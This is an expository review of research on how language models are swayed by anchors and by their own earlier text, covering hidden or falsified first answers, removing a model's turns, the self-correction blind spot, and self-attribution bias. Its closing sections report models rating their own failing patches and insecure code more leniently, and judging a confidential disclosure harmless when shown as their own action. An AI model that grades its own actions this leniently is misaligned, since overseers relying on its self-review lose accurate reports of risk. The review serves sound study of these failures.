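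More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the models. Across all six biases, the scores of reasoning models were on average 0.031 further from zero than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning especially well for Claude and GPT-5.1, because the same model ran with reasoning on and off.

Kraishan's measure uses the size of each score regardless of sign, and each average comes from only ten answers, so random variation alone produces scores above zero. Reasoning could therefore raise the measure by making a model's answers more variable, even if the bias stayed the same. The tests also covered fairly short reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens and Claude never came close to the two higher limits, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason for much longer.

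Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that consistently shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. On four of the other five, all seven models leaned the opposite way, though this was statistically reliable only for framing, in which the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. It would therefore be misleading to describe these models as having human-like biases overall, or to average their results across biases.

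In a further test, Kraishan added one instruction to the anchoring scenarios: restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five scenarios, which no increase in reasoning had achieved. The result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Five scenarios are too few to give much certainty, since all five results would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

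It is still surprising that restating the anchor weakened its pull, since restating it repeats the number in the model's own text and closer to the answer, and either change might have been expected to strengthen the effect. However, the instruction covers every number in the prompt, so it may have drawn the model's attention to more relevant figures. It could also have made the model treat the anchor as one item in a list. Asking the model to restate only the anchor would help distinguish these explanations.

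### How much the set-up changes the result

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested how much a researcher's design choices affect the conclusion of an anchoring experiment. She combined different model families, system prompts, anchor distances, ways of delivering the anchor, questions and rules for handling extreme answers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment.

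The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative, meaning that answers moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive. A researcher could therefore choose versions to support the conclusion that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. Testing several models doesn't prevent this if the researcher can pick the models after seeing the results. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports consistent anchoring in three models from different families, which would look thorough even if most of the other versions gave different results.

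The range alone doesn't show how unreliable a typical experiment is. With 2,430 versions, a few extreme results will occur by chance. The index also divides the difference between the average answers by the distance between the anchors. If the average answers differ by 5 for reasons unrelated to the anchors, the index is 0.05 when the anchors are 100 apart and 0.5 when they are 10 apart. Some strongly positive or negative results may therefore reflect ordinary variation divided by a small distance.

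Even one small experiment can lead to contradictory conclusions, depending on the model. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked five models a pricing question, 20 times with each version of the prompt. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13 per cent and GPT-4.5 had one of 6 per cent, while the other three models gave the same answer every time. Because those three models' answers never varied, 20 runs provide no more information than one, and a single pricing question can't show whether the models would resist anchors on other questions.

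Flexibility in experimental design is a familiar problem in psychology, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try hundreds of versions. Vaccaro points out that running another version of an experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the abandoned versions go unmentioned in the published paper. She recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before collecting data. She also recommends that they disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand, since a prompt used after 15 rounds of testing may have been kept because it gave the expected result.

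Some of the experiments on outside numbers follow part of this advice. Before the main data collection, Jhang published the hypotheses, screening rules, analysis plan and the smallest effect that would count as meaningful. *Bias by Necessity* describes both of its human experiments as preregistered, but readers have to request the plans from one of the researchers.

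## Experiments that change what a model sees of its own earlier text

A model's own earlier answer can also act as an anchor, although rereading it usually adds no evidence. Researchers have measured this influence by hiding the answer, falsifying it, attributing it to another model, or removing all of the model's turns from the conversation.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small openly available model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

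The researchers then presented the question again, followed by the model's first answer in its own turn and a new message from the user. The message told Gemma what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, and invited Gemma to keep or change its answer. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy freely. They varied three things:

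- The model's turn contained either its first answer or "xx".
- The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was itself only "xx".
- The advisor's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

The experiment had 36 conditions (2 × 3 × 6), and Gemma answered every question once in each. On average, it changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The effect of hiding the answer depended heavily on the advice.

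| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None ("xx") | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed with the first answer | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12 per cent follows from the others in its column. Some of those changes are random, because the researchers used a temperature of 1, at which an unsure model may choose differently on a second try. A visible answer could prevent this switching without making the model more certain.

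Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence, calculated from the logits of the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly as high as it should have been. The researchers call the extra confidence a choice-supportive bias. Their experiment would be difficult to repeat with people, who remember what they have just answered.

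Masking the answer with "xx" keeps placement nearly constant. Both versions have the same turns in the same order, and the model's turn differs in length by only a character or so, so the question and the advice stay almost equally far from the final request. Deleting the turn would also have changed the conversation's structure. The user's wording still differs between versions, since the user tells the model either that it can see its original answer or that "xx" has replaced it. A model could treat the replacement as a sign that the answer was wrong.

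### Copying, competing information and authorship

Hiding an answer removes both its content and its connection to the model, so Kumaran and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why a visible answer has so much influence.

One experiment tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. The model had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, which it could always do correctly. In some conversations, the researchers put the wrong answer in the model's turn. The model then changed the answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was visible, so it was still processing the question.

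The same result also shows how much a false answer can influence a model. In about a quarter of cases, the model kept an answer it would never have given by itself. The average covers all kinds of advice, so the wrong answer may not have been the only cause. The mistakes were also easy to recognise, whereas a model that doesn't know a city's latitude is much less likely to notice that someone has changed its answer.

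Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to anything in the context than to what they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context along with the first answer. The model still changed its answer much less often when the answer was visible (17.2 per cent) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent). The main text reports no significant difference between the size of this effect and that in the original experiment, but a figure caption describes it as significantly lower. Either way, a preference for information in the context can't explain the whole effect.

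The third experiment comes closest to isolating source. The researchers left the first answer where it was but told the model that it came from another language model of similar size. The model changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. In Khullar and colleagues' terms, changing the explicit attribution was enough to remove the effect, even though the structure of the conversation stayed the same.

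This is strong evidence that a visible answer influences the model because the model treats it as its own. But the researchers also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original experiment gave no such warning about the first answer, so the warning may account for part of the difference. Stating the same accuracy for both supposed authors would separate the two explanations.

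The earlier answer influenced the model only when the model was told that the answer was its own, even though the letter and its position didn't change. In the previous experiments, by contrast, an unrelated number used as an anchor could influence a small model even when nobody vouched for it.

### How much weight the advice deserved

A model that changes its answer after hearing advice may be right to do so. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model has chosen option B with a confidence of 0.75, and an advisor with 70 per cent accuracy recommends A. There are two ways this could happen:

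- B is correct and the advisor is wrong. The probability is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225.
- A is correct and the advisor is right. The probability is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175.

Confidence in B should fall to 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.175), or about 0.56, so the model should keep its answer. If the advisor had recommended B, confidence should have risen to 0.525 ÷ (0.525 + 0.075), or about 0.88.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. In the example, a change of that size would reduce confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, and the model would switch to A. Agreeing advice had close to the ideal effect, changing confidence by 1.095 times the ideal amount. Opposing advice also had too much influence when the first answer was visible, with a ratio of 2.0 after the researchers corrected for the extra confidence from seeing the answer.

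With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only when the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not if its confidence was below a certain threshold. The table compares that threshold with the ideal rule.

| Accuracy of the opposing advice | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
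| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is 50 per cent accurate is no better than guessing between two options, and the researchers told Gemma that 50 per cent was chance. Gemma still usually followed the advice unless its confidence was above 0.77.

The benchmark assumes that the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This is questionable because the researchers told Gemma that the advisor had trained on exactly the same data. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation implies. But shared mistakes can't justify following an advisor that is no better than chance.

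Three other models also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, harder questions so that accuracy would be similar. The table shows the results after opposing advice. The last two columns give the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal confidence, on average, so negative numbers mean too little confidence.

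| Model | Changed answer, hidden | Changed answer, shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

Seeing their first answer brought the two Gemma models' confidence closer to the ideal. The models gave too much weight to both their own answer and the opposing advice, and the two errors partly cancelled out. In Gemma 3 27B, they cancelled almost completely on average, although individual answers could still be far from the ideal. Hiding a model's earlier answer removes one of these biases but not the other, which could make the final judgement worse.

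Seeing its earlier answer made little difference to GPT-4o when the advice opposed that answer. With no advice, it changed its answer 35.2 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7 per cent when it was visible. Testing only one of these situations would have given a misleading picture of how strongly GPT-4o keeps to its answers. A fifth model, a small DeepSeek one, changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it than after advice that opposed it, so the researchers didn't analyse it further.

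### New information after a first answer

An experiment on medical decisions in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an earlier answer can reduce the effect of new information and can also change it in other ways. If the earlier answer acted only as an anchor, it should only reduce the effect.

Four models received descriptions of two patients and gave a pair of probabilities for how strongly each patient should have priority for treatment. Treatment had an 85 per cent chance of working for Person A and an 82.5 per cent chance for Person B, and if it worked, either patient would gain about 20 quality-adjusted years of life. The models then received the question again with an added sentence contrasting the patients on one of eight attributes, such as income, sex, veteran status or whether they cared for someone.

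In the conversation version, the model could see its first answer when it gave its second. In the other version, the model received the second question in a fresh call, with no record of the first. For each model and attribute, the researchers compared how far the new sentence moved the probability towards Person B between the two versions.

The difference between the versions was statistically significant in 16 of 32 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 of the 16, the sentence moved the probability further towards Person B in the conversation, and in the other 5 it did so in the fresh call. The direction depended on the model:

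| Model | Significant differences (out of 8) | Further towards B in the conversation | Further towards B in the fresh call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Gibson and colleagues report that the two versions often moved the probabilities in opposite directions. Anchoring that only kept the second answer close to the first could shrink a shift but not reverse it, so something else must have contributed. In a conversation, the new sentence is the only thing that has changed since the model last answered, so the model may infer that the user expects it to matter. In a fresh call, the same sentence is one detail among several. The researchers similarly suggest that the difference is connected to models' tendency to infer what a user wants or a test requires.

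The experiment doesn't show that the first answer caused the difference, because in the conversation the model has also read the case and the request before, and the prompt is longer. Replacing the first answer with "xx", as Kumaran and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the answer from that of being asked twice. The comparison also covers only the low-stakes version of the task, in which both patients would eventually receive treatment, and each combination of model and attribute had only 20 runs.

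Even so, the result matters for bias testing. A developer who tests each question in a fresh call may find that a patient's income doesn't affect the model's answers, then deploy the model in conversations where it does. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the test would more often find an effect that doesn't appear in conversations.

### Removing the model's side of a conversation

The experiments so far concern one short answer. In a long conversation, a model may have written thousands of words, including guesses it made before it had all the facts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models would do better without seeing their own earlier text.

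They used 627 tasks from a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, including school mathematics, database queries, computer code and calls to outside software. In one version, the user gives the full task in one message. In the other, the user reveals it over several turns, for example by giving the price of an item in one message and the discount in the next. The five models scored 14 to 22 points lower, on average, on a 100-point scale when the information arrived in pieces.

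Li and colleagues then replayed the conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite only its final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovered about a seventh of the average loss from receiving the task in pieces.

The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling outside software but fell by 13.3 points on coding tasks. Removing earlier replies lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 14.9 points across all tasks but raised the scores of the other four models. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

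Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which alone could improve the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues also ran 264 conversations with "Acknowledged" repeated until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, so length explains little of the gain, although a reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is unlike anything in a normal conversation.

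To find out which replies mattered, the researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when given the task in pieces, and replaced one reply at a time. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the final score. Most replacements made no difference, and about one in ten made the result worse.

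The 63.7 per cent figure probably overstates how common harmful replies are. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. A model's answers vary between runs, so some of these conversations would have gone better on another attempt anyway. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success regardless of the replacement, about 47 per cent of conversations with six attempts would have at least one success. The observed figure for tasks with a right or wrong outcome was 48.4 per cent. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, even at temperature 0. The average across all 2,973 conversations doesn't have this problem, because it includes those that had gone well.

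A reply's position was a poor predictor of whether replacing it would help. Replacing earlier replies helped slightly more, and distance from the final question made almost no difference. The last reply before the question therefore does not necessarily have the most influence, although it would if recency were the main cause.

### Real conversations

In the benchmark, every message contains part of one task, but real users change the subject, ask unrelated questions and abandon ideas. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested anchoring.

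Four models answered the user's messages given either the full conversation or one of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared each response based on a reduced version with the one based on the full conversation, with the two shown in random order.

| What the model saw of the earlier conversation | Result compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
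| Only the latest message and reply | Often about as good |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally relevant |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries made the models' responses about a quarter shorter, partly because the models repeated less of their earlier text. So much text could be removed partly because 36.4 per cent of the later messages made sense on their own.

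The earlier replies in these comparisons came from the collections, so most were off-policy, meaning that the model being tested had not written them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history, removing them no longer clearly lowered quality. Removing text may do less harm when the model could write it again from the user's messages.

The researchers also looked for cases where an earlier reply had made a later one worse, which they call context pollution. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE when its earlier reply was in the context, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out. A judge model labelled 14.3 per cent of 729 GPT-5.2 responses as polluted in some way.

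One experiment tested whether long prompts caused the errors by replacing the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost inevitable, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context.

The test doesn't show that authorship matters either, because the model might have copied the same wrong setting from code the user had pasted. GPT-5.2 did treat the filler as its own writing in at least one response, and apologised for sending unrelated garbage. To find out whether treating text as its own makes the model more likely to spread mistakes, an experimenter would have to put the same text in the user's turn.

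### When a model's own history helps

A model needs its earlier text when the user refers to something that appears only there. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues describe, a user asked for references and then complained that the second one didn't work. The model couldn't tell from the user's messages alone what that reference was. In another, a user asked for a way to set up storage drives and then listed several corrections, which were specific enough for the model to start again without its first attempt.

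The drop in coding scores in Li and colleagues' experiment may have a similar explanation. A model that writes a program in stages can extend its last version, but if that version is no longer in the prompt, it has to rebuild the program from scattered requests. The researchers didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on the tasks overall.

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, a collection of 209 Chinese test conversations with up to 76 turns, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) separated tasks by what the model has to keep track of. They report that keeping the model's replies helped it remember minor details that affected the answer much later. In one task, a user complains about cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks which flowers are easy to grow at home. The model has to remember the cat and leave out lilies, which are toxic to cats. The user mentions the cat only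 once, but a helpful reply is likely to mention it again, so keeping the replies may leave the fact in the conversation twice.

Keeping only the user's messages worked better when facts changed over time. In a pricing task, for example, the user raises a price and later returns to the old one. The model may have written out the full price list after each change, leaving several outdated versions in the context. Ye and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 Pro giving a price that the user had already replaced, and attribute the error to the outdated values in its earlier replies. In a third type of task, where the model had to wait to act until certain conditions were met, removing its replies made little difference.

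Together with the results for code, this suggests that no single rule for keeping or deleting a model's replies will suit every conversation. A reply that repeats a fact helps while the fact is true and does harm once the fact is out of date. The main results of *Hy-MultiTurn* can't measure this effect, because in most of its tasks each model reads its own earlier replies, so the models being compared don't have the same context.

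### Altered steps and invented examples

A model also reads its own text within a single reply, so researchers can change a step in its reasoning to see whether the conclusion changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. The final answer changed often on some tasks, where the model relied heavily on the written steps, and rarely on others, where it mostly ignored them.

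If the answer doesn't change, the model may have corrected the mistake, or it may have settled on an answer without using the steps. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on even numbers is similarly ambiguous, since a model that rejects a false answer may have checked it or may simply have solved an easy problem again.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had models keep a running total over many turns and made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. The models then made more new mistakes, even though a step counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, right or wrong. Reasoning models, which can work through each step before answering, were much less affected. Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that larger models also rely too heavily on their earlier responses.

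One explanation is that a model treats its history as a sample of the kind of text it should continue. A conversation full of wrong totals is more likely to continue with another wrong total. Unlike in anchoring, the new mistake doesn't have to resemble the old ones.

A model's own text can also help it reason. Gwak and colleagues (2026) found that inventing an example while solving a problem helped models more than reading the example back later. This resembles the generation effect in human memory.

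The cause must be different, however, because a language model performs the same calculations on a sequence of tokens whether it wrote them or received them. The advantage of inventing the example over reading it must therefore come from a difference in the context, such as the other reasoning the model wrote with the example or the example's position relative to the problem.

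## Experiments in which a model judges or corrects its own work

The model that carried an old setting into its t-SNE code did not correct the mistake, even though it was in its context. It might have caught the same mistake in code a user had pasted. Researchers test for this difference by showing a model the same error, or the same piece of work, once as its own and once as someone else's.

### The same error in two turns

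Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models questions that came with a wrong answer. One example asked what 1 + 1 is and supplied the answer 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the wrong answer was in the user's message, but ended its turn without adding anything when the wrong answer was at the start of its own turn.

Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as follows:

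blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ends with the right answer. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7 per cent of the errors in the user's turn and 42.7 per cent of those in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57 per cent. Dividing by the accuracy for errors in the user's turn is meant to exclude errors that the model doesn't know how to correct. A model that recovers equally often from errors in both turns has a blind spot of 0, even if it rarely recovers from either.

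Tsui tested 14 openly available models without reasoning on three sets of questions. The first has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 mathematics problems with mistakes that earlier language models actually made. The table gives the average accuracy and the blind spot calculated from those averages.

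| Questions | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's turn | Blind spot | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 45% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79% | 79.6% |
| Mathematics, errors from earlier models | 20.0% | 62.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

Tsui reports an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across all the models and questions. The average was 62.8 per cent when four of the models worked on logic puzzles and tracked objects that changed places. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5 and 41.4 per cent.

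The models varied widely on the trivial questions. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout still reached the right answer 97.6 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did so 0.4 per cent of the time. The two Qwen models can solve school mathematics problems, so their failures on questions such as which letter follows A can't be due to missing knowledge.

The format may partly explain these results, however. A model that receives a user's message has to write a reply, but a model whose own turn already contains a complete answer can stop there. The two versions therefore differ in whether the model has to write anything, as well as in who appears to have made the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the turn, and limits the claims to "conversational role" instead of authorship.

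### What "Wait" does

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, and the model continued from there. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. On the trivial questions, the models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the error was in the user's turn. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the mathematics problems.

These results show that the models could correct many of the errors they had left alone, but not why adding "Wait" helps. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, but it also starts a new sentence, so the model can no longer stop at the wrong answer. "But" and "However" do both too. Testing a neutral opening such as "Also" would help to separate the two effects.

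Reasoning models often write such words without help. When the error was in a school mathematics problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" 72.5 per cent of the time. The reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, which means the model recovered more often from errors in its own turn. Qwen3-32B allows a direct comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off. With errors in its own turn, its average accuracy was 4.5 per cent with reasoning off, 79.3 per cent with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4 per cent with reasoning on. The figure of 64.5 per cent is therefore a poor guide to models that reason before they answer.

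Every question in this benchmark contains an error, so it can't show whether a word that prompts a model to look for mistakes also leads it to change right answers to wrong ones. This could happen in ordinary use, where many first answers are right. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems, had five non-reasoning models review their own answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. When a right answer became wrong, it was usually because the model had found a fault that wasn't there.

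### Errors the models really made

In the main experiment, the model had not made the errors presented as its own. Tsui also ran a separate test on mistakes that three small models had made themselves and had not corrected. Each model's accuracy on these mistakes in its own turn was zero by definition, so the blind spot formula would always give 100 per cent. Tsui instead presented each mistake to the same model in the user's turn and counted how many it corrected.

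The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, depending on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65 per cent of the inserted school mathematics errors when they were in the user's turn, but from only 10 per cent of its own errors in one collection of mathematics problems. Leaving out the hardest problems in that collection raised its recovery rate there to 12 per cent.

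Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch. But they may overstate the effect of the source, because the model got a second attempt at each question, and some second attempts would succeed wherever the first answer appeared. A fair comparison would also give the model a second attempt with the mistake in its own turn. Moving the mistakes to the user's turn left about nine in ten of them uncorrected, so for small models a lack of knowledge probably matters more than the source.

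*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) also studied real errors. Three older models each attempted 500 school mathematics problems, and Li tested them on the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Errors | Recognised as wrong | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected within three rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
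| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Recognising an error and correcting it seem to be separate abilities here. Claude 3 Haiku recognised few of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected slightly more of them than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. But the recognition test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution wrong would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 82 per cent may partly reflect a general tendency to label solutions wrong.

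Li argues that stronger models make fewer errors but that these are harder to correct. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate of 17 per cent is based on only 30 errors, of which it corrected 5, and has a confidence interval from 6 to 35 per cent. Li also reports that all three models did worse when given their own guess at where the error was, but in the results table DeepSeek-Chat did better with this hint, correcting 8 errors instead of 5.

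The solutions in Li's tests were always in the user's message, so the experiment can't measure how the turn they appear in affects the results. It does show that many real errors remain even when a model sees them outside its own turn and is directly asked to check the solutions.

### Correcting an answer without mentioning the error

A user who asks a model to check its work wants to know about any mistake, even if the final answer is right. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) counted a correction only if the model explicitly named the wrong claim and rejected it. They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who reordered premises.

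In one experiment, researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and later asked the model to audit that reasoning. In the comparison versions, they added a second copy of the claim outside the model's reasoning, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in a memory supplied by the system. The audit request was the same in every version, and the model had to respond to it, so it couldn't avoid a correction just by ending its turn.

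The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one of the outside versions significantly increased the rate of explicit corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the logic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never named the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 93 per cent of them when the user repeated it. These figures use the best of four outside versions for each combination, so they somewhat overstate the effect. Nine of the 12 combinations remained significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

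Repeating a claim also draws attention to it and moves it closer to the audit request. To check whether these effects were enough on their own, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, this raised the rate by only about 7 percentage points from a baseline of 16.7 per cent, and the increase could have been due to chance. Presenting the copy as a memory entry raised the rate to 70 per cent.

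Part of this gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Plain tags that didn't assign the claim to anyone raised the rate to 40 per cent, and the memory label added another 30 points. General warnings were much less effective. With a warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B named the false claim in only 3 per cent of cases, fewer than with the ordinary request.

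Relabelling the claim hardly improved the final answers. Accuracy changed by at most 17 points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to single it out and reject it.

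This differs from Tsui's result, where the turn had a large effect on the final answer. The audit request may explain the difference. A model asked to check work will often redo the calculation regardless of who made the mistake, and the source then mainly affects whether the model reports the mistake. Tsui did not ask the models to check the work, so many never redid the calculation.

As in Tsui's experiment, the difference was small or absent in models that already did well. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B named 77 per cent of the false claims without any relabelling. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 named all the false claims in every version. The researchers selected problems on which a model had failed to correct itself without an audit request, so the figures don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

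### Ratings of a model's own code

Khullar and colleagues had ten models from the Claude, Gemini, Gemma and GPT families rate the same work in a fresh user turn, in the reply that had produced it, or in a later turn of the same conversation. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a more favourable rating in either of the last two formats than in the first. Every model showed this bias, but not all of them showed it on every task.

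In the main coding experiment, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for reported software faults collected in SWE-bench, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Each fault comes with tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked.

They measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

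| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh user turn | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| The reply that produced it | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |
| A later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, and no single threshold can undo that. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order of the patches, and therefore AUROC, would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by requiring a higher rating.

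### What the high baseline implies

An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model that reads a patch without running it. A model that could judge code this well in general could write several patches for each problem, submit the one it rated highest and solve many more problems. The failing patches in this set were therefore probably easy to spot. Alternatively, the problems may have differed so much in difficulty that a model could predict failure from the problem alone.

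Khullar and colleagues tried to keep the scores below the maximum by choosing problems that an older model, Llama-70B, had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The fresh-turn ratings reached the maximum anyway. On patches with subtler faults, a fresh reader would make more mistakes, and the damage from self-attribution could be larger or smaller than it was here. The fall of 7 to 10 points shows that the format can make a good judge worse, but it isn't an estimate of the loss in ordinary code review.

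The ratings also come from only two models. According to the figure's caption, GPT-5 wrote the patches and rated its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches as an outside judge. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when GPT-5's patches appeared in Claude's own turn. This suggests that the format alone doesn't worsen the ratings, but Claude may be less sensitive to the format than GPT-5.

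### Security and other judgements

The pattern also appeared in judgements about security. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own earlier work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh prompt, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

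Some of the computer-use results may overstate the bias, because the researchers left out of the comparison cases in which a model denied taking the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. These cases may include some of the models' most critical responses to actions presented as their own.

The results were less consistent when models rated essays that someone else had written. Khullar and colleagues report that the models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it was presented as their own. But seven of the ten models in their ranking have negative scores, and according to the caption, positive scores favour the model itself. Either most models were harsher on essays presented as their own, which contradicts the text, or the caption has the signs reversed.

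### Stated authorship and real authorship

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a model that it wrote something is enough to produce the bias. They kept insecure patches in the user's turn and attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three attributions. The ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn and the model had actually written it.

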